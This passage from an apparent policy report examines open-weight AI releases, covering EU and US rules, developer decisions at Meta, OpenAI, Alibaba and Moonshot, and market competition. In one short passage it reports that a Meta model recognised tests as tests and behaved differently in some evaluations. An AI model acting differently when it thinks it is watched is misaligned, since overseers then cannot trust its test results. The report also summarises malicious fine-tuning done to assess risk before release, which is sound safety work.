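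None of this addresses inno3's other complaint. A developer can qualify in full by publishing the weights under Apache 2.0 with a short manual and a summary of the training content, even though nobody could rebuild the model from these materials.

### Publication in American export law

American officials have mostly defined openness by whether the public can get a model's weights. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI commissioned a study of models whose weights were "widely available". NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that carried out the study, took the phrase to mean that the public can download the weights or get them in some other way. The licence does not matter under this definition, so the leaked weights of Stable Diffusion were widely available before Stability AI had given the public permission to use them. The order created no special duties for models with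 widely available weights, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave openness legal consequences. The rule mainly concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. It applied to closed models trained with 10^26 calculations or more, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a company needed a licence to export these weights to any country. Officials would normally approve exports to a group of close allies and refuse them elsewhere.

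The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) states that models with "widely available model weights" were not subject to its export controls. The exemption rests on a rule older than AI, which excludes "published" technology from American export regulations. This is why nobody needs a licence to post a chemistry textbook abroad. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a note to the law firm's clients, traces the exemption to the regulations' definition of "published". Technology counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a public website.

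The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) could have made an exception for AI, but it deliberately left developers free to publish model weights. The framework described how advanced models might help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and how the same models might widen access to healthcare and education. It concluded that the benefits of allowing publication outweighed the risks for now, partly because the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. Requiring an export licence for a file also achieves little once anyone can download it, but this reason applies only to models that are already public, and the framework let developers publish new ones too.

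Under the rule, a company with a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to a laboratory in Shanghai, and officials would almost certainly have refused it. The company could have posted the same weights online for anyone to download, including that laboratory, without a licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for controlling only a narrow class of models and leaving most open development alone. That description is fair, but controlling open models would have meant requiring government permission to publish, which is a much bigger step than controlling a private transfer.

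The exemption also meant that a closed model's weights needed no licence if the model had taken less computing to train than the most advanced open-weight model, presumably because a foreign buyer could download a better model. The Bureau used computing as a stand-in for capability, but an efficient developer may produce a better model with less computing.

The controls covered closed derivatives of open-weight models only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 calculations or a quarter of the computing used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. Once training the most advanced open-weight model took more than 10^26 calculations, the limit would have risen with any further increase in that model's training computation.

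Nobody ever had to comply with the AI diffusion rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to prepare, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Officials were told not to enforce it, and the Bureau promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the government kept the underlying legal powers. In 2026, the government sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before transferring its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person anywhere.

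### State laws in California and New York

California and New York have laws aimed at the most advanced models, and neither exempts open weights. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available for others to use, modify or copy. A developer that posts a model's weights must therefore publish the same report on the model as one that launches a chatbot.

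California's SB 53 distinguishes between released and unreleased weights in one place, where it requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. This duty would make no sense for weights that anyone can download. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiations that brought it close to SB 53, also bases its duties on computing power and company size. Small start-ups are exempt from the main duties of both laws whether their models are open or closed, and large technology companies can't avoid those duties by publishing their weights.

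### Kimi K3 under three tests

K3 is a useful test case because Moonshot published the weights but wants money from the companies that sell access to them. The licence names no price, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the agreements large hosts must sign give Moonshot up to 30% of their revenue from K3 (*开源AI“免费午餐”结束？*, "Is open-source AI's 'free lunch' over?", 2026).

K3 fails the Open Source Initiative's test on both its licence and its undisclosed training data. Tech Policy Press' *Open Washing Is Everywhere in AI* also concludes that K3 is not open source.

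K3 also fails the EU test, but only because of its licence, since the missing training data doesn't count against it here. The Commission excludes licences that make some commercial users obtain a separate one, and it counts charging some users but not others as monetisation. If Moonshot deleted the clause about hosts and charged nobody, K3 would meet the conditions on licence and payment. It might not gain much, because a model close to the best closed ones has probably used more than 10^25 calculations in training, so it would be classed as a systemic risk and lose the exemption.

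K3 passes the American publication test because anyone can download the weights, and the licence lets people copy and redistribute them. Large hosts need Moonshot's agreement to sell copies, but this restriction seems a weak legal objection, because their customers can get the same file free from a public site. K3 would have failed the test before Moonshot posted the weights on 27 July, because it was available only as a service.

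In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau also claimed authority over closed models, including Chinese ones, that were trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn doubted that the Bureau could enforce this. A foreign developer that published its model's weights would have removed the model from that authority.

The results are different for Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Like K3, it fails the Initiative's test, but its Apache 2.0 licence satisfies the EU's condition, and the public can download it. A French or German buyer who hears both models called "open" therefore learns very little about either developer's obligations under the AI Act.

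### What developers gain from the label

In the EU, a developer that can call its model open source avoids paying for two sets of documents and, if it is based outside the EU, a European representative. This gives developers, particularly small foreign companies, an incentive to claim the label, and they make the first judgement about whether their models qualify. The Commission's power to impose fines makes a careless claim riskier than it was before August 2026. A company that wrongly relied on the exemption could lack the technical documentation when officials ask for it.

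Exempt models can create extra work for the companies that build on them. A start-up that makes a recruitment tool from an ordinary closed model is entitled to documentation of the model's abilities and limits. If it builds on Qwen3.8-27B instead, it may get only basic instructions and have to find out the rest by testing.

The exemption also fits its stated purpose rather loosely. The Commission defends it partly as a reward for transparency, yet Moonshot must prepare the extra documents because it charges large hosts, even though K3 came with more documentation than Qwen3.8-27B. One could also defend the rule on the ground that a company earning money from a model can afford the paperwork, but that justification is about money rather than transparency.

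Willison (2026) noticed that Moonshot's materials consistently call K3 "open weight" rather than open source. 凤凰网 nevertheless described both K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as open source. Such descriptions have no legal force in the EU, where the licence determines whether a model counts as open source.

A developer can't pass a publication test just by calling a model open, since the weights are either available or not. But the test rewards publication, which may be what a government worried about a model least wants to encourage. It also lets one developer's release change the rules for others. If the Diffusion Rule had survived, a company in Beijing could have loosened American controls, without the American government having any say, by publishing a model trained with 3 × 10^26 calculations. Every closed model trained with less would have dropped out of the controls that day, and the limit for closed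 derivatives would have risen to 7.5 × 10^25.

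## Who decides on releases today, and for what reasons?

The company that trains a model almost always chooses whether to publish its weights, and a few executives make the final decision. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, concedes in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that the chief executives of all the leading AI companies have "extensive authority over model releases". Their reasons are mostly commercial and strategic. A safety test can stop a release, but the developer usually designs the test, sets the pass mark and judges the result.

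The table shows what eleven developers publish and what they keep back.

| Developer | What it publishes | What it holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8-Max and many smaller Qwen models | Max's image input and built-in tools; training data |
| DeepSeek (China) | Its main models, including R1 | Training data |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3, after selling it as a service first | Training data and much of the training code |
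| Z.ai (China) | Its GLM models, including GLM-5.2 | Training data |
| MiniMax (China) | M2.7, free for non-commercial use | Commercial rights; training data |
| Meta (US) | Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder, its strongest line; training data |
| OpenAI (US) | The two gpt-oss models | Its main GPT models; training data |
| Google (US) | The Gemma models | The Gemini models; training data |
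| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 3 and smaller models | Some commercial models, such as Mistral Medium 3; training data |
| Nvidia (US) | The Nemotron models and much of their training data | Some of the training data |
| Ai2 (US) | OLMo, with its data and code | Very little |

The Chinese companies mostly publish their best models, or something close to them. Cheng (2026) reported in *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* that in July 2026 Moonshot released K3, Alibaba was preparing to open Qwen3.8-Max, and people expected the full version of DeepSeek's V4 soon. Meta, OpenAI and Google publish models well below their best. Ai2 is a non-profit institute that exists to do open research, so it has little reason to keep anything back.

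### Publishing the smaller or older model

A developer that wants some of the benefits of openness can publish a weaker model and keep selling its best one. Google publishes smaller models, including a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights that a hobbyist can run at home, but offers Gemini only as a service.

Meta has used both size and age to decide which models to release. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it had distilled from its much larger Muse Spark. A compressed version fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to Meta's download page, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. In October Meta also published a large model, Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights, of which the model uses 42 billion for each word it produces. By then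 Meta had a better model, Muse Wonder. It had just launched that model and wants to keep it proprietary, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

Moonshot eventually releases everything, but it sells access first. For about eleven days in July, K3 was available only through Moonshot's app and API, which The Decoder described as "turning interest into customers".

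When a company publishes a small model and keeps its large one closed, it is hard to tell why. A weaker model takes less business from the company's paid service and is also less useful to someone planning an attack, so a company that cared only about revenue and one that cared only about safety could make the same choice. Outsiders need other evidence, such as the tests the company ran beforehand or how it responded to competitors.

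### Winning users and trust

DeepSeek's R1 made the little-known company famous worldwide within days of the model's release in January 2025. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, the release also had a psychological effect on other Chinese developers, who stopped asking whether they could build such models and began asking how to do it well. In an interview with the newsletter aiproem, Tiezhen Wang, who used to head Hugging Face's work in the Asia-Pacific region, discussed how DeepSeek changed the commercial logic of openness and how the makers of Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax use openness to win attention and recruit researchers.

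Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has published small models since 2023, so its openness did not begin with R1, but it now also publishes its flagship, GLM-5.2, which is free to download and use commercially. The company's founder, Tang Jie, defended the policy in an internal memo in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Tang argued that security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers. The memo came shortly after Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on China's best open models.

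Tang's argument suits Z.ai's business. A bank in Frankfurt that would never send its documents to a server in China can run GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Z.ai earns nothing directly from that bank, but it gains a user who knows its models and may later pay for support or a hosted version. According to Cheng, the company had more than four million registered users on its own platform by March 2026, though that figure doesn't show how many came because of the open weights.

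OpenAI gave a national version of the same reason for gpt-oss. Its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) describes AI models as "a form of soft power" and argues that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards that others follow. OpenAI hoped that open weights would draw "swing states", meaning uncommitted countries, towards American AI. It was also thinking of ordinary customers, such as governments whose data may not leave the country. R1 had shown that these customers could get a strong open-weight model elsewhere.

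### Selling chips and cloud services

Some developers make their money from something models need. Nvidia sells most of the chips that run large models, so it gains from almost any popular open-weight model, including those from other companies. Any company that hosts Kimi K3, for example, needs chips to run it.

Nvidia's chip sales may explain why it is unusually generous with its models and data. It has released a post-training dataset with millions of samples for its Nemotron 3 models, and it publishes its own build of an open Meta model. A company that made its money by selling access to Nemotron would be more reluctant to give competitors the training data. Nvidia loses little if a competitor uses the data to train a better model, because the competitor will probably train it on Nvidia's chips. Open models also spread demand for chips over many buyers, which is useful to Nvidia because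 its biggest customers, such as Google, design their own.

Alibaba releases open-weight models and also runs a cloud business. When Alibaba Cloud published Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it pointed readers to the free weights and, in the next sentence, to the same model as a paid service on its own platform. A programmer can try the download on a laptop, build a product around it, and rent Alibaba's computers when the product has too many users for the laptop. eWeek reports that Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models.

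Selling cloud services is a weaker motive for releasing weights than selling chips, because customers can run the model on another company's cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Meta's Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). If they do the same with a Qwen model, they earn the hosting revenue from a model that Alibaba paid to train. This is presumably why Alibaba's licences for its larger models now require big hosts to negotiate.

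### Protecting revenue: Alibaba closes its best models and reopens them

For a year and a half, Alibaba kept its best models closed. It began the Max line in January 2025 and sold each version only through its own service and chat app. It put smaller Qwen 3.6 models on Hugging Face but kept Qwen3.6-Max closed. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Qwen3.7-Max was also closed, and Moonshot and Z.ai traded the lead in open weights during this time.

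Alibaba changed course in July 2026, within days of K3's launch. It offered a preview of Qwen 3.8 at a tenth of the standard price and said that open weights were coming soon. Moonshot had promised to open K3 but had not yet done so. The Decoder judged that Alibaba was probably trying in part to disrupt K3's momentum, when Moonshot had reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue and was planning to go public. Quartz (2026) reported that Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max as a paid service on 3 August and promised the weights for the following week. Alibaba had never before opened a model of that size.

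Alibaba gave up less than the word "reopened" suggests, because the weights were text-only and the licence set terms for big hosts. It got the attention that comes with a free flagship and kept a claim on much of the money. Still, the episode shows how quickly a competitor can change a release decision. Alibaba had good commercial reasons to keep its best model closed in June, and by August it had better ones to publish it. Neither choice seems to have had much to do with whether the model was safe to release.

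### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

OpenAI followed a more careful process when deciding whether to release gpt-oss in August 2025. Users can train a downloaded model to stop refusing requests, so testing whether gpt-oss refused dangerous ones would have been a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do with it.

To simulate an attacker, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They called this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered model with other open-weight models and with o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI.

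Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" danger level in biology if it could give real help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI had already placed o3 below that level. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall, so OpenAI placed it below High too and went ahead with the release.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI acknowledged that the release could increase what people can do with open models in biology, but considered the increase small.

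OpenAI judged gpt-oss by two kinds of standard. The High level is a fixed limit, at least until OpenAI revises its policy. The comparison with DeepSeek and Moonshot concerns marginal risk, so its result depends on what other companies have already published. If R1 and K2 had never come out, gpt-oss would have looked like a much bigger step with the same test scores.

OpenAI asked outside specialists, including the research organisations METR and SecureBio, to review how it ran the tests. It adopted some of their recommendations and declined others, and the specialists had no vote on the release. Inside the company, a group of senior staff reviewed the results and advised the leadership, and a committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release over safety concerns. OpenAI published the results on the same day as the weights, so other people could report mistakes only after the release. By that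 evening, thousands of people had the weights.

OpenAI didn't release the training data, but it published a paper on the worst-case tests and a long document on the models' abilities and safety. These were fairly detailed, which is why Zhang and others can argue about a difference of 1.2 points.

### Meta's change of policy

Meta was for several years the best-known corporate supporter of open weights. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). By July 2025 he was allowing that Meta might withhold some models because of their risks. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it the first Meta model to stay closed.

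eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta cited safety, and Meta's test results give that explanation some support. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. The model scored too well for Meta to rule out that it would help someone build a weapon, though the tests did not prove that it would. Meta then added safeguards and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower", which its policy requires before a launch.

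Those safeguards depended on Meta running the model. They included training the model to refuse dangerous questions, and systems to spot users who kept trying and to track suspicious behaviour over long periods. Neither kind would remain effective on a downloaded copy, so the rating that justified launching Muse Spark as a chatbot could not have justified publishing its weights.

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests because users would have no access to the weights. It did test a version that had never had safety training, which gives some idea of what the model can do without refusals. OpenAI went further when it tested gpt-oss, adding dangerous skills as well as removing refusals.

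Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk set Muse Spark's risk level in consultation with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, tested the model, and another external team looked for ways around its refusals. Neither has the power to block a launch under the process Meta describes. Meta published about 150 pages of results but withheld some details of the safeguards to prevent people from bypassing them.

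#### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Four months later, Meta began publishing weights again with Muse Glimmer. Its safety policy covers "Frontier AI", and Meta decided that Glimmer did not meet the definition because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's safety team still tested Glimmer's knowledge of biology and chemistry, but it only "inferred" the ratings for hacking and loss of human control because the stronger Muse Spark had passed. Inferring them seems reasonable for a model that is weaker across the board, although Muse Spark was rated as a service and Glimmer's users would have the weights.

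The biology scores, from three tests of practical laboratory knowledge, show why Glimmer was an easy case. Meta published the Muse Spark scores in a separate report, so small differences between the columns don't mean much.

| Test | Muse Spark (closed, April 2026) | Muse Glimmer (opened, August 2026) | Kimi K3 (opened, July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular biology | 54.4% | 41.5% | 58.9% |
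| Human pathogens | 55.7% | 52.3% | 59.6% |
| Virology | 49.7% | 37.0% | 48.0% |

The last column matters more because it shows that by August anyone could download K3, which did about as well on these tests as Muse Spark, the model Meta had rated high risk in April. Meta had already found in April that one open-weight model, which it didn't name, beat Muse Spark by 56.3% to 50.0% on tasks close to the real steps in making a biological weapon. Keeping Muse Spark's weights private therefore protected the public less than Meta's rating implied, and less still once K3 was out.

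In October Meta published the weights of a newer version of Muse Spark, called Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is version 1.2. Three months earlier, Meta (2026) could not rule out that version 1.1 was high risk before safeguards, in hacking as well as in biology and chemistry. Version 1.2 was presumably at least as capable. According to Chen, Meta said it had given the open version extra safety training and that this version met the thresholds of the company's risk policy.

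Extra safety training is a weak safeguard if a user can undo it. Meta released Muse Spark Open with software for further training, which businesses need to adapt the model but which also makes the safety training easier to undo. Meta therefore needs to test how the model performs after somebody has tried to make it dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta could better defend the release by citing K3's scores, because an attacker who wants help with virology gains little from a second model of about the same strength. But that defence considers only the risk added by the release, so it would have allowed Meta to publish as soon as a competitor did, whatever Meta's own tests found.

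Commercial pressures changed over the same months. Fortune (2026) notes that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which had released their main models openly. Keeping Muse Spark closed gave Meta a competitive model to sell. By October it had the stronger Muse Wonder to sell instead, so it could give Muse Spark away. Safety and business reasons favored the same choice each time, so the published record can't settle which of them decided it.

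In September, between the two open releases, Zuckerberg told an interviewer that some laboratories were training more advanced models "and then not even releasing them", and called this "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He was objecting to companies that let nobody outside use their best models, so his criticism doesn't necessarily conflict with Meta's approach to Muse Wonder, which people can use as a service. But anyone who can use a model only through Meta still depends on Meta for access.

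### The case for leaving the decision to developers

People who want developers to keep the decision argue first that developers know the most about their models. A developer has watched the model through months of training, knows what went into the data, and can test versions that outsiders never see, such as the version of Muse Spark without safety training. An official or an outside panel would have to rely on the company for most of this information when deciding about a model that might be out of date in six months.

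The developer also pays for the training, and if a release is a commercial mistake, the company's shareholders and staff suffer for it. On this view, the people who took the risk of building the model should choose whether to sell it, give it away or do both. A company that expects others to overrule it may build something else, or build in another country.

Zuckerberg also argues in Meta's August essay that AI is probably the most competitive industry in history and that a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", so a rule that delayed American releases by even a month could hand that lead to foreign companies. He therefore prefers that companies work closely with the government, including by giving it early access to half-trained models, rather than face a fixed review that every release must pass. His argument is strongest against a slow review by one country, and weaker if the review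 is quick or other countries also adopt it.

The essay also makes a more principled argument about power. If several companies decide separately, no single mistake or bias determines what everyone can use. When Alibaba kept its best model closed, people could download one from Moonshot or Z.ai. A central authority with a veto could close all of them at once. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg said he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks that other people discuss. Dispersed choice is a good check on excessive secrecy but a poor one on reckless publication, because one willing company is enough to get a model out, however cautious the others are.

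The argument from knowledge is partly right, but developers know less than it suggests. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. Meta found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. Zhang reports that Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. If the developer does know most, that is a reason to make it share what it knows, but it doesn't follow that the developer should judge alone.

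The money a company spends on a model is a better argument for keeping it closed than for publishing it. A company that has spent $500 million on a model has a strong claim not to give it away. But if somebody uses the published weights to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who had no part in the decision.

Zuckerberg doesn't defend complete discretion either. He writes in the same essay that it would not be in the world's interest for any one person to be the sole decision-maker on how the most powerful AI is released, and he gives Meta's independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This is a stronger check than the process for Muse Spark, in which two executives set the risk level. But the directors still answer to shareholders, and Zuckerberg controls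 most of the votes. Their new power also covers only safety, so the criteria would give them no grounds to object if Meta stopped publishing weights because a competitor was making money from them.

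## Do open weights spread market power or concentrate it?

Open weights have made access to AI models easier to sell and cheaper to buy, but they have hardly reduced the market power of the companies that own the chips and data centres. Market power is a company's ability to charge high prices or dictate terms because its customers have no better alternative. Closed developers still take most of the money on the marketplaces that publish figures. Open weights affect each kind of company between the chip factory and the customer differently.

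### How open weights could weaken large companies

A company that hosts an open-weight model pays for chips, electricity and staff, but usually not for training. Any other company with enough chips can offer the same model, so a host that charges far more than its costs should lose customers to a cheaper one. With a closed model, the developer decides who else may sell it, and most developers sell only directly or through a few big cloud companies. Cheap open models may also push down the price of closed ones, because customers can threaten to switch.

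Open weights also let companies enter the market without training a model from scratch. A start-up that wants to sell an assistant for tax lawyers can't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on pre-training, but it can fine-tune a downloaded model on tax cases and rent computers to run it.

Supporters add that open weights prevent lock-in, which is when leaving a supplier is so hard that customers accept bad terms. A company that builds a product on a model writes instructions for it, tests it and works around its quirks. If the model is closed and the developer doubles the price, the company must pay or redo that work on another model. If the weights are public, it can move to another host and keep the same model.

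### Why power may stay where it is

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) accept that open models can be easier to inspect, reuse and build on. But they argue that openness alone doesn't shift much power, because besides weights, a company needs computing power, data, people to label and check the data, and a way to reach customers. A few large companies control most of these.

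Market power is most clearly concentrated in computing. Anyone who downloads a large model needs specialised chips to run it. Nvidia makes most of these chips, and the user will probably rent them from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. New users of a free model therefore become paying customers of very large companies. Training a better model would take far more chips, as well as data that the downloader doesn't have.

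Distribution works in a similar way. Meta can put a new assistant in front of everyone who uses WhatsApp, while a start-up with the same weights has to persuade people to install its app.

Large companies can also profit from openness directly. Widder and colleagues cite PyTorch and TensorFlow, the free software that Meta and Google developed for building neural networks. A company can easily hire outsiders who have learned its tools and fit their work into its own products. Publishing weights can have the same effect, since a developer can study what thousands of strangers do with its model and copy the best ideas. Widder and colleagues also accuse companies of invoking openness to win lighter regulation.

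Open weights might bring in many companies that use models but drive out some that train them. A company that trains a middling model and charges for it has to compete with others that give their weights away, so investors may not fund it.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Hosts can undercut each other's prices while Nvidia sells chips to all of them, so market power has to be assessed separately for hosts, developers, cloud companies and chipmakers.

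### Competition among hosts

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected prices and usage from the marketplace OpenRouter between July 2023 and December 2025. They checked many of their findings against company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. (Two of the four authors work for Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.)

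One count of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mainly because newcomers started running open-weight models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports a further rise from 78 to 131 over the following year, presumably using a different counting method.

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores on a combined index of eight benchmarks. Open-weight prices also changed more often, in 10.5% of weekly observations weighted by use, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Anthropic, for instance, launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

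Hosts compete mostly over popular models. In the month to early December 2025, 137 open-weight models on OpenRouter had only one host, and 14 had ten or more. A customer using an obscure model may have no other host to switch to, even though the weights are open.

Hosts of the same model also differ in speed, even though the weights are identical. Some produced text more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cut its price by 10% gained only slightly more than 10% in usage. If customers saw the hosts as interchangeable, the price cut would have brought a much larger increase. So hosts have some room to charge more than their rivals, at least in the short run.

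Licences can weaken price competition too. Most of the first outside hosts of Kimi K3 charged the same price as Moonshot. 凤凰网 reported that large hosts have to give Moonshot up to 30% of their K3 revenue. A host paying that share can't undercut Moonshot by much.

### Who gets the tokens and who gets the money

Until late 2025, most buyers chose closed models over cheaper open-weight ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models never took more than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, despite costing a tenth as much as comparable closed models. MIT Sloan's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* (2026) describes a separate study, co-authored by the economist Frank Nagle, in which closed models took nearly 80%. Either the benchmarks missed something customers cared about, or many customers hadn't tried open-weight models.

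The shares changed quickly in 2026. The table combines figures from OpenRouter and Vercel, an American company whose AI Gateway passes requests from other companies' software to the models those companies choose.

| Marketplace | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRouter | Week of 1 December 2025 | 31% | Not given |
| OpenRouter | Week of 23 November 2026 | 78% | Just over a quarter |
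| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | Not given |

The July figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figure comes from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

OpenRouter attributes much of the change to agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. At each step, an agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model. In October 2026, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Small price differences matter a great deal at that volume, and open-weight models became good enough to do the work during the year.

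Closed developers kept most of the money. In July, Anthropic had 30% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and 65% of the spending. On OpenRouter in late November, closed models had 22% of the tokens and nearly three-quarters of the spending, so a closed token cost roughly ten times as much as an open-weight one on average.

Total spending on OpenRouter also grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Even if closed developers had received every dollar in January, their revenue from the platform would still have risen about sixfold. Open-weight models are evidently being used for a lot of new work, but I see no sign in these figures that they have reduced closed developers' income.

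Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* models what happens when a cheap open rival appears. Customers who get little value from AI switch to the rival, and customers who get a lot stay with the premium model. The closed developer's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their business between the two.

Customers have sorted themselves much as the Toulouse model predicts, but the price cuts are harder to find. The average price of a token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July. It would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models, so the saving came from customers who moved to cheaper models. Vercel values all requests at list prices, which would hide any private discounts. In the same month, Anthropic's average price went from 3.4 to 4.4 times the average of all other developers.

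Open weights explain part of the fall in prices. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) ("OpenRouter's annual report") gives OpenRouter's breakdown of an 84% drop in the average price per token between January and November 2026. Customers' switch to cheaper open-weight models accounts for 28% of the drop. Reusing stored input, which costs much less than processing it afresh, accounts for 33%. A larger share of input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens, accounts for 16%.

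#### Evidence on lock-in

Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code. Among the thousands of teams that processed more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came back on 1 July after the US government had forced it offline for three weeks, and its daily volume soon returned to its previous level. Nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before.

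This is weaker evidence for open weights than it looks. The gateway makes it just as easy to move between closed models, so much of the freedom to switch comes from the gateway. Companies that chose a gateway also probably wanted to switch anyway. In the Azure records, which cover more established businesses, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of companies used only one model in a given month, and most of the others put over 90% of their use into one. These companies may have found it hard to switch, or they may have been content with the model they had.

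### Competition among developers

Two studies of downloads from Hugging Face give very different impressions of who leads.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of them work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to its internal logs. They counted one download per user per day. Most of their analysis also excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because old software often fetches such models automatically.

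Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. Power then spread out, and after Stable Diffusion appeared, thousands of hobbyists made their own versions of image generators. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%. In 2025 concentration began to rise again, this time because of Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen took 14% of downloads of models made in the last year of the study. China as a whole had 17.1%, just ahead of the United States with 15.8%.

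*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found far more concentration. It tracked about 1,500 of the main language models up to March 2026. By then, Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 476 million, out of about 2.04 billion in total.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, adds up the squares of all the market shares, so ten equal companies score 0.1 and a monopoly scores 1. On Lambert and Brand's download figures, Qwen and Llama alone contribute 0.462² + 0.233², or about 0.27. American officials reviewing a merger treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated, though the comparison is loose because nobody pays for these downloads.

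The studies differ mostly because they measure different things. Longpre and colleagues included models for images, speech and search, where Qwen is less important. They also tracked a new kind of intermediary, the companies and volunteer groups that compress other people's models so that they run on ordinary computers. Three such groups account for more than 22% of recent downloads. Lambert and Brand looked only at language models and counted every request for a file, including repeat requests from the same user. Their figures are useful for seeing who supplies the foundation models that others build on, which is increasingly Alibaba. In February 2026, 69% of new derivative models on Hugging Face used a Qwen model as their base, up from 1% in January 2024.

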